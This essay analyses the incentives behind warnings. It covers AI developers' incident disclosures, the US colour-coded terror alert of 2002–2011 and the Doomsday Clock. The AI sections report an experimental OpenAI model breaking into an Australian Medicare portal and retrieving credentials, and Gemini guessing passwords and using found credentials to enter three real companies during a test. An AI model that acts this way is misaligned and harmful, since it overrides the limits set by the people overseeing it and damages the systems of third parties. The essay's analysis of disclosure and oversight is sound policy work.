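*Developers* have reasons to warn too much and too little. Claiming that a new model is dangerously capable may attract customers and investors, whether or not the developer intends it to. Admitting that the model broke into someone's computers is more likely to prompt an investigation. CNA's *OpenAI faces Senate probe into Hugging Face incident* reports that a US Senate subcommittee began examining OpenAI after the company disclosed that its models had compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a firm that hosts AI models. But Senator Josh Hawley, who launched the investigation, complained that OpenAI had left out important details, so disclosing more might have spared it some of the scrutiny.

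Developers sometimes support regulation. According to Business Standard's *US senators call for AI rules after Anthropic researchers' safety warnings*, OpenAI has urged Congress to adopt mandatory safety requirements, including rules for reporting incidents. This is compatible with self-interest, because a company that is alone in disclosing its failures may look worse than its rivals, and a law would make the rivals disclose theirs too.

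*Evaluators* depend on developers for access to models, and sometimes for income. METR, for example, needed OpenAI's approval before publishing its post on GPT-5.6 Sol. An evaluator may also have to report its own mistakes. In May 2026, Google's Gemini broke into three real companies during a test run by the security firm Irregular, which had accidentally left internet access open. Reporting such an intrusion embarrasses both the evaluator and its client. Irregular reported the intrusion to Google about two months later.

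*Campaigners* need attention, which a warning brings them whether or not it proves true. If a warning is worth A to the warner in attention, the private threshold becomes

(blame for a false alarm − A) / (blame for a false alarm + blame for a miss)

If a false alarm and a miss would each bring her blame of 10, her threshold for warning is 50% when warning brings no attention and 10% when the attention is worth 8 (A = 8). Once A reaches 10, she gains by warning about everything. The same formula applies to a developer whose warning also serves as an advertisement. Campaigners who expect to be around for years have more to lose from false alarms, because a reputation for raising them would deprive campaigners of the attention they need.

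*Officials* may be blamed for holding back an industry that their government wants. The Free Press Journal's *'I Mean There Could Be, Yeah'* quotes President Trump saying that his administration was considering controls on AI but didn't want restrictions that would leave America second to China. The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches* reports that the Australian government was weighing new regulation while encouraging American AI companies to invest. An official there could be criticised for scaring away investment or for missing a danger, and a serious incident gives her more reason to fear the second criticism than the first.

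### The Medicare breach

In June 2026 an experimental OpenAI model broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system, while working on a question about public spending on medicines. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) uses documents tabled in the Australian parliament to reconstruct most of what followed.

| Date (Australian time) | Event |
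|---|---|
| 19 June | The model breaks into the portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the breach |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Agency staff find the email in a daily check of the inbox |
| 15 September | The agency confirms that the vulnerability exists |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office learns of the breach |
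| 24 September | The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, tells the public |

OpenAI therefore knew about the breach for at least 29 days before it told the agency, and it sent the report to an address meant for tip-offs from the public. Jason Kwon, its chief strategy officer, later told a parliamentary inquiry that the company had wanted to understand more of the facts first. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports that he also drew the lesson that it is better to inform people "even with partial information".

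OpenAI's first account was unreliable even after the wait. In its email of 10 September, OpenAI reported no evidence that the model had accessed credentials, such as passwords or access keys. By the end of the month, it said the model had retrieved some, according to IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026). An earlier, vaguer message would have let the agency close the portal weeks sooner. It would have done little harm if the intrusion had proved trivial, so OpenAI should have set a low threshold for sending it.

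Part of the delay was on the Australian side. The agency hadn't detected the intrusion itself, and the news took nine days to get from its inbox to the prime minister's office. Albanese called the direct implications minor, and the government says nobody's personal information was accessed.

None of this shows why OpenAI took so long. Simple self-interest doesn't explain the delay, because a company that cared only about avoiding blame might have kept quiet. Kwon agreed that the breach might never have come to light if OpenAI hadn't sent the email.

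### The Gemini intrusions

Google's case concerns what a company owes the public once it has told the victims. In a test, Irregular gave Gemini a simulated target that shared its name with a real company. Gemini guessed a password to enter one real company's systems and used credentials it found online to enter those of two others. Google says Gemini stopped each time after identifying the systems as real. Google informed the three companies, according to The Brussels Times' *Google's Gemini accessed three external computers guessing login credentials during test*, and a spokesperson said it had notified the authorities.

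The public heard about the intrusions only in September, when Google confirmed them after questions from the Wall Street Journal. Google said the intrusions had caused no harm and so did not warrant public disclosure (News, *Google confirms AI model breached 3 real firms during May security test*, 2026). It compared them to a bug bounty programme, in which companies pay outsiders to find flaws in their systems. Jack Cable, who runs the AI security company Corridor, replied that models were exceeding their bounds and carrying out real cyberattacks.

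Google's argument is reasonable if disclosure is meant to help victims protect themselves, since the victims already knew. It is weaker if disclosure is also meant to show how often models do this. Irregular said the case was similar to earlier ones and not a new problem, but finding the problem at a fourth developer is useful evidence about how common it is. Until the story came out, Google was one of the few leading laboratories that hadn't disclosed a security lapse (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*), so anyone comparing the laboratories by their public records would have thought Google safer than it was.

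### Changing the incentives

A developer that knows an intrusion happened only has to decide whether to disclose it. If disclosure would harm the developer by an amount D, and being found out after staying silent would harm it by F, the developer is better off disclosing only when the chance of being found out is above D/F. If D is 10 and F is 50, that chance has to be above 20%. Remedies can encourage disclosure by reducing D, increasing F or making discovery more likely.

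A *duty to report*, with a penalty for breaking it, increases F. If the penalty raised F to 200, the developer would disclose whenever the chance of discovery was above 5%. In November 2026 Australia announced a new regulator that could penalise companies for failing to notify the government "rapidly" of cybersecurity incidents, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The details are unsettled, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) quotes the underlying recommendation, which is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with a time limit. OpenAI and Anthropic have told the Australian parliament that they would welcome such a duty.

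The government is also considering a criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from causing harm. This gives developers a reason to prevent intrusions, but it also increases D, because a company that reports an intrusion may be supplying evidence against itself. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that companies are expected to get some protection from penalties if they report in time. Without that protection, the new offence could weaken the reporting duty.

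Reporting duties also produce more reports, many about trivial events. OpenAI has already notified more than 100 organisations of incidents involving its models. A regulator that receives hundreds of hurried notices will need enough staff to sort them. Otherwise, the important ones could sit unread, as OpenAI's email did for a day and a half.

*Thresholds fixed in advance* protect a warner from being blamed in hindsight, since she can show that she followed the rule. They also make it harder for her to find reasons for silence once the facts are embarrassing. Their effect depends on their wording. Google could have kept the Gemini intrusions private under a rule that required disclosure only of harm, but not under one that covered any unauthorised access. OpenAI's own disclosure framework, released two days before Google's confirmation, covers models that act without authorisation, but it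 is a weaker commitment than a law because OpenAI can change it.

*Independent evaluators* make discovery more likely if the developer doesn't choose them, pay them or control what they publish. Australia plans to have its AI Safety Institute assess models and to penalise companies that refuse. The institute wouldn't depend on developers' goodwill, but it would still have a conflict of interest because it belongs to the government department responsible for industry. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, has asked where qualified testers will come from.

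*Protection for staff who speak out* reduces the blame for false alarms. An employee who reports a danger may lose her career if she is wrong, while the blame for a miss is spread over everyone who kept quiet. If a false alarm would bring her 50 units of blame and her share of the blame for a miss is 1, her private threshold for reporting is 98% confidence that the danger is real. If protection cuts the blame for a false alarm to 1, the threshold falls to 50%, which may still be far too high when the danger is a catastrophe.

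California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act protects safety staff at AI developers who report a catastrophic danger that they have reasonable cause to believe in. An employee who wanted to tell Australia about a break-in at a statistics portal might not qualify, because the danger was hardly catastrophic. But reasonable cause is the right kind of test, because it depends on what the employee knew when she spoke. She keeps her protection even if the danger turns out not to exist. If the law protected only employees who turned out to be right, she would still face most of the blame that keeps people quiet.

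## The US colour-coded terror alert, 2002–2011

The colour-coded terror alert that the American government ran from 2002 to 2011 is one of the clearest examples of fear of blame influencing a public warning. Officials risked their careers if they lowered the level just before an attack, but only complaints if they left it unchanged. The national level never dropped below the middle of the scale in those nine years.

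After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the government issued a series of broad warnings, which many people complained were too vague to use. President George W. Bush set up the Homeland Security Advisory System in March 2002 to standardise such warnings. The White House's *Homeland Security Presidential Directive-3* (2002) defined five levels and suggested measures for federal agencies at each.

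| Level | Risk of attack | What agencies should consider |
|---|---|---|
| Green | Low | Training staff, checking buildings for weak points |
| Blue | General | Testing communications, updating emergency procedures |
| Yellow ("elevated") | Significant | Watching critical places more closely, coordinating emergency plans |
| Orange | High | Working with police or the National Guard, restricting access, moving or cancelling public events |
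| Red | Severe | Positioning emergency teams, restricting transport, closing public buildings |

The system was mandatory for federal agencies and voluntary for states, cities and companies. The attorney general set the threat level until early 2003, when the secretary of homeland security took over. The secretary normally consulted a council of the most senior officials. They considered whether a threat was credible, corroborated, specific or imminent, and how grave the consequences might be. The White House wanted "qualitative assessment, not quantitative calculation", so the colours did not represent probabilities.

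The public got little guidance. The Department of Homeland Security's web page *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2009) recommends an emergency kit, a family plan and continued vigilance, which are sensible at any alert level. The political scientists Shapiro and Cohen recount in *Color Bind* (2007) that when the level rose to orange over the 2003 holidays, officials told people to travel as usual. The head of a group that campaigned for better public warnings asked Congress why, if the threat was serious, nobody needed to behave differently. In *Modifying the Color-Coded Threat Alert System* (2009), the security writer Bruce Schneier objected that giving people a vague feeling of dread they can do nothing about achieves what terrorists want.

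### The record

The Department of Homeland Security published a dated list of the changes, with its reasons.

| Dates | Level | Applied to | Main reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 March 2002 | Yellow | Whole country | Launch of the system |
| 10–24 September 2002 | Orange | Whole country | A senior al-Qaeda member's account of attacks timed for the anniversary |
| 7–27 February 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Reported plans against hotels, apartment buildings and other lightly guarded places |
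| 17 March–16 April 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Attacks expected in response to war in Iraq |
| 20–30 May 2003 | Orange | Whole country | Bombings in Saudi Arabia and Morocco |
| 21 December 2003–9 January 2004 | Orange | Whole country | A surge in intelligence reports around the holidays |
| 1 August–10 November 2004 | Orange | Financial firms in New York City, northern New Jersey and Washington | Unusually specific information about targets |
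| 7 July–12 August 2005 | Orange | Mass transit | Bombings in London |
| 10–13 August 2006 | Red | Flights from Britain to the United States | To match Britain's own alert level |
| From 10 August 2006 | Orange | Other commercial flights, joined on 13 August by those from Britain | Remaining plotters and possible imitators |

The country as a whole spent 93 days at orange and the rest at yellow. Officials never used green or blue. The Department of Homeland Security's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010) still listed aviation at orange in November 2010, more than four years after the British alert.

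### How little yellow could tell anyone

Someone who guessed "yellow" every morning without checking would have been right about the national level 97% of the time. This limits how alarming a glimpse of yellow could reasonably be. By Bayes' rule,

P(attack, given yellow) / P(attack) = P(yellow, given attack) / P(yellow)

The top of the right-hand fraction can't exceed 1 and the bottom is about 0.97, so yellow could raise a person's estimate by at most 3% of its value, for example from 1% to 1.03%, even though the level was officially called "elevated".

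A signal that rarely changes can still be useful, like a smoke alarm that is silent almost every day but rightly makes people run when it sounds. If half of all attacks had come on orange days, orange would have multiplied the probability of an attack by 18 and yellow would have roughly halved it. But if officials chose orange on days that were no more dangerous than the rest, neither colour gave any information about the risk of an attack.

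The public had almost no way to tell which was closer to the truth. According to Shapiro and Cohen, none of the orange alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. Only the August 2004 alert was publicly linked to later arrests, in London, and there is no evidence that the alert led to them. An alert that scared off an attack would have looked like a false alarm, an example of the prevention paradox.

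The colours also mixed probability with severity. Orange could mean a likely small attack or an unlikely enormous one, and these call for different precautions. The American Psychological Association pointed this out within weeks of the launch and suggested stating probability and severity separately.

### One alert for a whole country

Washington couldn't order states or companies to protect themselves, so an alert had to persuade them that protection was worth the money. Shapiro and Cohen set out the reasoning of someone responsible for one of N possible targets:

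chance of being hit = P(attack, given alert) / N

Suppose there is a 1% chance of an attack in any fortnight. The government raises the alert before 80% of attacks, and also in 10% of the fortnights when no attack is coming. An alert then raises the probability of an attack to about 7.5%, or 0.0075% for each of 1,000 equally likely targets. If extra guards are worth hiring only when a target's risk exceeds 0.1%, nobody will hire them, however much they trust the government. If the alert names ten targets, each faces a 0.75% risk and should hire guards. Even if people came to believe that the government raises the alert in half of all fortnights without an attack, they would estimate the risk to each of the ten at 0.16%, which is still high enough to justify the guards.

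Shapiro and Cohen nevertheless prefer building trust to giving details. Details can expose intelligence sources, and people the alert doesn't mention may relax just as the terrorists look for an easier target. They propose that the government negotiate in advance with states and industry which precautions to take and what kind of evidence would trigger each one. A company asked to double its guards would then know roughly how serious the intelligence was without seeing it. The alert system's designers had planned something similar in 2002. Agencies and local officials were to spend a year writing protocols for what to do at each level, but other work got in the way and they never produced them.

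### Easy to raise, hard to lower

An alert had no end date, so it lasted until somebody took responsibility for lowering it. The Christian Science Monitor's *Panel to Homeland Security* reports that politicians were unlikely to use the bottom two levels, regardless of the intelligence, because their opponents could use an unexpected attack against them.

Suppose an official is 95% sure that a threat has passed. If she lowers the alert level and an attack follows, she takes 100 units of blame, so her expected blame for lowering it is 5 units. Keeping it raised brings 1 unit of complaints, so she will keep it raised until she is 99% sure. Now suppose the alert lapses after two weeks unless she produces fresh evidence of a threat. If an attack followed a lapse, much of the blame would go to the rule. If her own share fell to 10 units, she would let the alert lapse once she was 90% sure.

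An end date suits an alert about a threat tied to an anniversary or a holiday. It suits a warning about a dangerous ability in an AI model less well, because the ability doesn't fade after a fortnight, so a developer's precautionary rating needs a review date rather than an expiry date.

Officials sometimes lowered the national level for reasons other than a reduced danger. In February 2003, with war in Iraq approaching, the administration lowered it from orange to yellow partly to leave room to raise it again. An unnamed official told reporters that the administration wanted to avoid reaching red, which would have meant closing public facilities and perhaps causing a panic. Publicly, the department attributed the reduction to a review of the intelligence and the end of the Hajj, the Muslim pilgrimage. The level was back at orange 18 days later.

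### What agencies and the public did

The General Accounting Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, surveyed federal agencies, states and territories about the last three national orange alerts. GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004) reports that 16 of 24 agencies and 15 of 40 states had heard about at least one change in the alert level from the media before the Department of Homeland Security told them. In May 2003, journalists reported the move to orange before officials had decided on it.

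The notices often left out the information recipients most wanted. For the March 2003 alert, 4 of 25 agencies and 6 of 42 states received information about the timing of the threat. For the December alert, 8 agencies and 17 states did. After that alert ended, one agency kept its orange-level measures in place for another week because nobody had told it whether Washington was still at risk.

Most federal agencies said they always ran at high security and so had few extra measures to take. Their extra spending during the two alerts of spring 2003 came to less than 1% of their homeland security funding for the year. GAO warned that the cost figures were imprecise, and its survey couldn't show whether the alerts had made anyone safer.

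Polls cited by Shapiro and Cohen found that 73% of Americans could name the current alert level in March 2003. Only 57% thought the system gave useful information, and 9% had changed their daily routine because of an alert. People knew the level but had been given no reason to act on it, so warning fatigue doesn't explain these figures.

Police responses weakened after the first alert. In September 2002 the police in Phoenix, Arizona, put officers on twelve-hour shifts, but they did nothing comparable for later alerts. Utah raised its own level for the first orange alert but stayed at yellow for later ones. This resembles the cry-wolf effect that researchers have looked for in tornado warnings, but there could be other explanations. Utah's officials cited the lack of specific information, and many places got no federal help with the cost of responding.

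### Alerts and the president's popularity

By August 2004, about 40% of Americans believed that politics wholly or partly explained rises in the alert level. A study published that autumn seemed to support them. Robb Willer, a graduate student in sociology, compared terror alerts reported in the Washington Post between February 2001 and May 2004 with Gallup's polls (*Grad Finds Correlation Between Warnings, Approval*, Cornell Daily Sun, 2004). Shapiro and Cohen report his main result, that Bush's approval rose by an average of 2.75 percentage points after a major warning, allowing for the economy and other events that usually affect approval. Approval of his handling of the economy also rose.

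An honest alert could also raise approval, so the study doesn't show that anyone issued one to win votes. It covers only a few years and one president, and it includes warnings issued before the colours existed. The alerts also tended to coincide with other news. The one in March 2003 came as the US invaded Iraq, which could also have raised approval, and statistical controls can't fully separate the effects of two events in the same week.

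Research at Michigan State University found that higher alert levels helped Bush shortly after the September 11 attacks but later hurt him, although public concern still jumped after each alert (The State News, 2004).

Tom Ridge, the first secretary of homeland security, gave the suspicion some support. He said in 2005 that others had sometimes pressed to raise the alert level on evidence he found weak, and he later wrote in a memoir that he had faced political pressure over the level.

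To repair the system's credibility, the department decided in September 2003 to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. It broke this rule after the London bombings of July 2005, when it raised the level for mass transit while announcing that it had no such evidence, although a precaution for trains was reasonable that day.

### Did the colours serve police and agencies better?

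In 2009 Janet Napolitano, the new secretary of homeland security, appointed a task force to review the system. According to the Homeland Security Advisory Council's *Summary of Teleconference Held on September 15, 2009* (2009), the task force concluded that the colours had worked reasonably well for governments, companies and emergency services but poorly for the public. Half its members wanted to keep the colours, which they thought clear and powerful, and half thought the colours had lost too much credibility to save.

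They did agree that, if the colours stayed, the system should have three levels, with "guarded" as the normal one, and officials should explain afterwards what had happened to each threat. According to Security Debrief, which reprinted the main findings, an alert would also drop back to "guarded" within 15 days unless credible intelligence justified keeping it up.

During the call, one council member said he believed New York and Washington had been at orange since 2001. The chairman replied that most of the country was at yellow and only aviation was at orange. The member may have been partly right, because New York City set its own level and was at orange in 2005 while the rest of the state was at yellow. Either way, people advising the department on the system were unsure what level applied where.

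There is better evidence that the system helped professionals plan than that its alerts helped them. The task force credited it with prompting thousands of agencies and companies to prepare measures for different levels of threat, and Shapiro and Cohen found that state and local plans had gradually adopted a common vocabulary. But in national exercises in 2003 and 2005, participants didn't know what various agencies were supposed to do during a red alert, and Shapiro and Cohen judge that the police almost completely ignored the system by late 2004.

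The alert for financial firms in August 2004 is the best evidence in favour of the system. It named a sector and three places, and when it ended the department said that permanent protections were in place that had not existed before. But its usefulness came from the details more than the colour. The colours never changed after August 2006, and officials told Good Morning America that they could tailor security better without changing them. Agencies could have kept a shared scale for their own planning without announcing it in every airport. The British government did much the same until 2006, keeping threat levels from the public and issuing warnings only when people could do something to protect themselves.

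### The replacement

The National Terrorism Advisory System replaced the colours in April 2011. It had two kinds of alert, according to GantNews. An "elevated" alert meant a credible threat without a specific time or place, and an "imminent" one meant that an attack was expected very soon. Every alert ended automatically on a set date, though the secretary could extend it if new information arrived. Alerts could go to the whole public or only to the police or companies concerned, and they would recommend steps to take.

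The new system answered most of the complaints about the colours, but officials hardly used it. According to *The Problem of Warning* (Grossman, 2015), a Stanford thesis finished that May, it had issued no alerts since it began. That period included the Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013. Officials may have had no usable warning of the bombing, in which case a lower threshold for alerts wouldn't have helped. But four years without an alert gave the public no chance to learn whether one would be worth heeding.

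In December 2015 the department added a third kind of message, the bulletin. ASDWA's *DHS Modifies Threat Alert System* (2015) explains that bulletins describe developments and general trends in terrorism that fall short of the threshold for an alert. This was a partial retreat from the 2011 design, which had tried to eliminate general warnings. A bulletin doesn't claim that an attack is near, so the department can use it to share background information without making alerts less credible. But a reader who learns only that the threat has changed knows little more than a traveller who heard that the level was orange.

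## The Doomsday Clock, a standing alarm that now includes AI

The Doomsday Clock is another public alarm with no end date, though no government runs it and nobody has to respond to it. It is a drawing of a clock on which midnight stands for a human-made catastrophe. On 27 January 2026 its keepers set it at 85 seconds to midnight, closer than ever, and gave AI as one reason.

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, a non-profit publisher in Chicago, keeps the Doomsday Clock. Albert Einstein, J. Robert Oppenheimer and scientists who had helped to build the first atomic bombs founded the Bulletin in 1945. In 1947 its editors asked the artist Martyl Langsdorf, whose husband had worked on the bomb, for a magazine cover. Newcott (2022), in *The atomic scientists' Doomsday Clock is now 75*, explains that she drew only the last 15 minutes of the dial. She put the hand at seven minutes to midnight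 because it looked right on the page.

Eugene Rabinowitch, editor of the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, decided every move of the clock until he died in 1973, when a board took over. Today's Science and Security Board consists of specialists in nuclear weapons, climate and new technologies, and it consults a second board that includes eight Nobel laureates. The main settings and reasons below come largely from the Bulletin's *The Doomsday Clock Through Time*.

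| Year | Time to midnight | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1947 | 7 minutes | Langsdorf's design |
| 1949 | 3 minutes | First Soviet atomic test |
| 1953 | 2 minutes | American and Soviet hydrogen bombs |
| 1963 | 12 minutes | Treaty ending nuclear tests in the atmosphere |
| 1991 | 17 minutes | End of the Cold War and deep cuts in nuclear arsenals |
| 2007 | 5 minutes | North Korea's nuclear test, and climate change for the first time |
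| 2015 | 3 minutes | Climate change and new nuclear weapons programmes |
| 2020 | 100 seconds | Nuclear and climate dangers, made worse by online disinformation |
| 2023 | 90 seconds | War in Ukraine |
| 2025 | 89 seconds | Leaders' failure to change course |
| 2026 | 85 seconds | Rivalry between the great powers and collapsing cooperation |

The Clock has moved 27 times, 19 of them towards midnight. Since 1991 it has moved away only once, in 2010.

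### How AI came to count

For sixty years, nuclear weapons were the only threat that clearly counted in setting the Clock. In a 2023 essay for the Kroc Institute, a peace research centre, the Bulletin's then president, Rachel Bronson, describes the 2007 decision to include climate change as one of the Bulletin's most controversial. In 2007 the board also began to consider the life sciences and other new technologies.

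The Doomsday Clock came to include AI gradually. John Mecklin, the Bulletin's editor, named AI among the emerging threats in January 2022. Two years later, the Bulletin cited it as one of the four main sources of risk, along with nuclear weapons, climate change and biological threats, according to The Conversation (2024).

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *2026 Doomsday Clock Statement* (2026) treats AI mostly as something that makes other dangers worse. The board fears that people will use AI to design pathogens that humans have no defence against, and that AI will spread disinformation, making it harder to agree on what to do about war, pandemics or the climate. The board also criticises the United States, Russia and China for building AI into their armed forces, and the Trump administration for revoking an earlier order on AI safety.

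A longer companion section, the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Disruptive technologies* (2026), explains the concern about AI in nuclear decisions. The head of US Strategic Command had said that a human would always make the final decision to use nuclear weapons, but that AI might become part of the systems that inform it. The board replies that a human who depends too heavily on a system nobody can inspect is a poor safeguard. Board chair Daniel Holz later added that AI could speed up decisions in a crisis and supply false information, as The Korea Times' *The Bulletin warns of global risks after Miwon Peace Prize win* (2026) reports.

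Two of the statement's four requests concern AI. The board wants countries to cooperate on reducing the chance that anyone uses AI to create biological threats. It also wants the United States, Russia and China to discuss guidelines for military AI, especially in nuclear command. Neither the statement nor the companion section discusses AI systems that escape human control, the danger behind many of the warnings of extinction, so reading the four-second move as support for those warnings would be a mistake.

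### Is it a measurement, a forecast or a symbol?

The case for calling the Clock a measurement is that the board that sets it looks at data. In Transcend's *Doomsday Clockwork* (2015), a reprinted set of answers to common questions, the Bulletin's former director Kennette Benedict says the board tracks figures such as the number of nuclear weapons, the level of carbon dioxide in the air and sea level rise. She compares its work to a doctor's diagnosis, which combines laboratory tests with judgement.

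Nobody outside the Bulletin's board can check the Clock's setting the way a second doctor can test for a diagnosed condition. *Some disagree that it is 100 seconds to midnight* (Vaidyanathan, 2022) describes a team of Stanford undergraduates who each spent several hours in the Bulletin's archives trying, and failing, to learn how the board converts events into seconds. Their captain wanted a published rubric, and when Vaidyanathan asked her for the right time, she laughed and suggested four minutes. If two boards saw the same evidence and chose 85 seconds and four minutes, an outsider couldn't tell which had made a mistake.

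The Clock also missed the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, which many people regard as the closest the world has come to nuclear war. It stayed at seven minutes to midnight throughout. Benedict explains that too little was known at the time. The setting makes more sense as a judgement about slow trends, such as arsenals and treaties, than as a measure of the danger on a given day.

A yearly judgement is slow to reflect a danger that changes quickly. The board published its 2026 views on AI seven months before OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra Critical in cybersecurity, and the Clock was still at 85 seconds in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *November 2026* (2026) issue. The next announcement is expected in January 2027, according to Talker News' *Will the Doomsday Clock tick closer to midnight in 2027?* (2026). Bronson has said that the board's deliberations culminate each November. If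 they still do, the Zero Energy result of 1 December came after the main discussion.

The Bulletin denies that the Clock is a forecast. Its president, Alexandra Bell, calls the Clock an assessment of present conditions and a warning that people can still act. But Scientific American's *How the Doomsday Clock Could Help Trigger the Armageddon It Warns of* (2018) objects that a clock approaching midnight implies a prediction, even if the Bulletin doesn't intend one.

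The Bulletin's statements about the Clock have varied in how much they sound like forecasts. In 1949 the editors told Americans not to expect atomic bombs within a month or a year. In 1953 they wrote that "only a few more swings of the pendulum" would bring atomic explosions from Moscow to Chicago, which sounds much like a forecast. In recent statements the Bulletin avoids such language but still says the probability of catastrophe is rising.

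Bell's distinction is reasonable up to a point. A mechanic who finds worn brakes can call a car dangerous without predicting a crash. But "dangerous" still means that a crash has become more likely, which is a claim about the future, and a customer may fairly ask how much more likely. The Clock doesn't show how much the risk has risen. The Conversation accepts that the setting is subjective and imprecise but argues that the critics miss the point, because the Clock is a symbol, or "for lack of a better term, a vibe". That seems the most accurate description, though experts do choose the position of the hand and publish their reasons.

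### Neither a hit nor a false alarm

The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists sets the Doomsday Clock without specifying a particular event, a probability or a date, so 79 years without a nuclear war cannot show that the Clock was a false alarm. If the Bulletin had put the average risk at 5% a year, that record would be strong evidence that it had exaggerated, because the chance of 79 years without a war would be less than 2%. At 1% a year, the chance would be about 45%, so the record would not be surprising.

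Because the Doomsday Clock's settings can't be scored for accuracy, critics can't show that it has cried wolf since 1947. Its defenders can't show that the settings were right either, since even a nuclear war in 2027 wouldn't establish that 85 seconds to midnight had been a better setting than five minutes. The board that sets the Clock also can't learn from its errors as a weather forecaster does.

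When people ask why nothing has happened, Benedict says that leaders have so far heeded warnings, opened lines of communication and negotiated treaties. This is the prevention paradox, and the evidence is mixed. Near misses support the claim that the danger was real. In 1995, the Russian military mistook a research rocket for a nuclear missile, and President Boris Yeltsin had to decide whether to strike back. The treaties show that leaders acted. But Mecklin speaks of "all the times sheer luck has saved humanity", and warnings did not bring about those escapes. Even where leaders did reduce the danger, they may have been responding to something other than the Clock.

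### The critics and their answers

The Clock's most serious fault, for anyone who has to act on it, is that it combines several dangers in one figure. Bronson admits that the mixture confuses some people, since a nuclear exchange could destroy civilisation in minutes while climate change takes decades. She replies that the Clock is meant to show only whether humanity is at greater risk than before, and that nobody can judge this today by looking only at nuclear weapons. Benedict adds that the threats affect one another. Water scarcity, for instance, could lead to wars that could become nuclear.

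Both replies justify considering the dangers together, but not publishing only one figure. If a new treaty made nuclear war less likely in the same year that AI made engineered pandemics more likely, the hand might not move, even though a health minister should be more worried and a defence minister less. The written statement would explain this, but far more people see the time than read the statement. In 2026, nobody outside the board could tell how many of the four seconds were due to AI.

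Another complaint is that the hand has almost no room left to move. When the Clock stood at three minutes, Scientific American's *It's Doomsday Clock Time Again* asked whether the keepers would soon have to move it in seconds, and they began doing so in 2020. The first move, in 1949, took off four minutes, nearly three times as much as now remains. Joseph Cirincione, a nuclear policy veteran, admires the Clock but worries that it will lose its power so close to midnight. "What does it mean to go from 89 seconds to 75 seconds?" he asked in 404 Media's *The Doomsday Clock Ticks Closer to Midnight. Does Anyone Care?* (2026).

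The board answered in 2025 that, with the world already so close to catastrophe, a move of even one second should count as a sign of extreme danger. That would work if the seconds had a fixed meaning. For example, the board could say that halving the remaining time means the risk has doubled, and the clock could then keep moving forward without ever reaching midnight. Without such a rule, readers have to guess whether the one-second move in 2025 meant more or less than the four-minute move in 1949.

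Ball (2023), in *Let's call time on the Doomsday Clock*, argues that a permanent red alert does not work as an alert. He compares the Clock to a scale from 1 to 100 that never drops below 99, because the hand has never been further than 17 minutes from midnight. This is a little unfair, since Langsdorf's dial shows only a quarter of an hour and the hand has covered nearly all of it. But his complaint fits the recent record well: in the fifteen January announcements from 2012 to 2026, the board moved the hand forward eight times, left it in place seven times and never moved it back. Someone who guessed "the same or worse" would have been right every year, like a traveller who assumed that the terror alert was yellow.

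The Bulletin could reply that the danger really has stayed high or risen for fifteen years, and that lowering an alarm to keep people interested would be dishonest. This is a good defence of the clock's settings, but it doesn't make them more informative. The journalist who interviewed Cirincione for 404 Media had covered the announcement for a decade and said he felt "numb and cynical" about it. The announcement comes only once a year, so the number of warnings from the Bulletin alone is unlikely to be the cause. He may feel this way because the warnings are always so similar, or because he hears plenty of other bad news.

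Fear can also discourage people from acting. The 2018 Scientific American essay argues that the Clock encourages fatalism, and that a public convinced of a threat may become more willing to accept a pre-emptive attack. It gives no case in which the Clock had that effect. Vaidyanathan cites Adam Mount, a defence analyst who has had to write to people who had suicidal thoughts because they believed nuclear war was imminent. But Mount was describing fear of nuclear war, which has many sources besides the Clock.

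Bell prefers to describe the remaining time as "a lifeline, a ladder, a way out", and the board publishes a list of remedies with each setting. In 2026 all of the remedies were for governments or the US Congress. Ordinary readers could only insist that their leaders act, whereas some alarms tell people to take shelter.

### Does reaching more people change anything?

The best argument for the Clock is that people notice it. Bell doubts that a plain statement from a group of scientists would reach as many people. Cirincione calls the Clock probably the most cited measure of nuclear risk in the world and says nobody who tried another symbol came close. It appears in the graphic novel *Watchmen* and in songs by The Who and The Clash, a level of fame that few risk reports can match. Ban Ki-moon, the former UN secretary-general, has called it "a global benchmark for existential risk".

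There is much less evidence that this attention does any good. Bell told 404 Media that more people were visiting the Bulletin's website and reading about nuclear weapons, climate change and AI. The article gives no figures, and events such as a war in Ukraine or the release of a new AI model could increase visits on their own. As for policy, the Bulletin's own history presents treaties as reasons for moving the hand, not as results of moving it. For example, it attributes the 1987 treaty that banned a class of nuclear missiles to the leadership of Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev and to public opposition in Western Europe.

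Vaidyanathan urged the Bulletin in 2022 to study systematically how the Clock affects public perceptions of nuclear risk. Because the Bulletin announces the date of each Clock announcement in advance, pollsters could survey one random sample in the week before and another in the week after. They could ask what people thought of each threat, whether they felt able to do anything about it and whether they had done so. Repeating the polls in years when the hand moved and years when it didn't would help to separate the effect of the setting from that of the publicity, though it wouldn't show whether any minister had changed a policy.

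### Rating threats one at a time

Some governments publish or keep *national risk assessments*, which work differently from the Clock. The Conversation describes them as formal, regular exercises in which officials rate a range of threats on a quantitative scale and write response plans for the worst ones. An official can then see which threat has grown and which department has to deal with it. The World Economic Forum's annual risk report also lists threats separately. The Forum surveys roughly 1,500 experts on which threats they consider greatest over the next two and ten years. The report therefore records opinion, but it does specify the periods.

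Separate ratings would suit AI particularly well because the dangers in the 2026 statement have little in common apart from the technology. Health officials would have to deal with AI-designed pathogens and military commanders with AI in nuclear command, and neither group could do much about false videos on social media. Each rating could rise or fall independently, and some could include a forecast with an event, a probability and a date, which people could later check.

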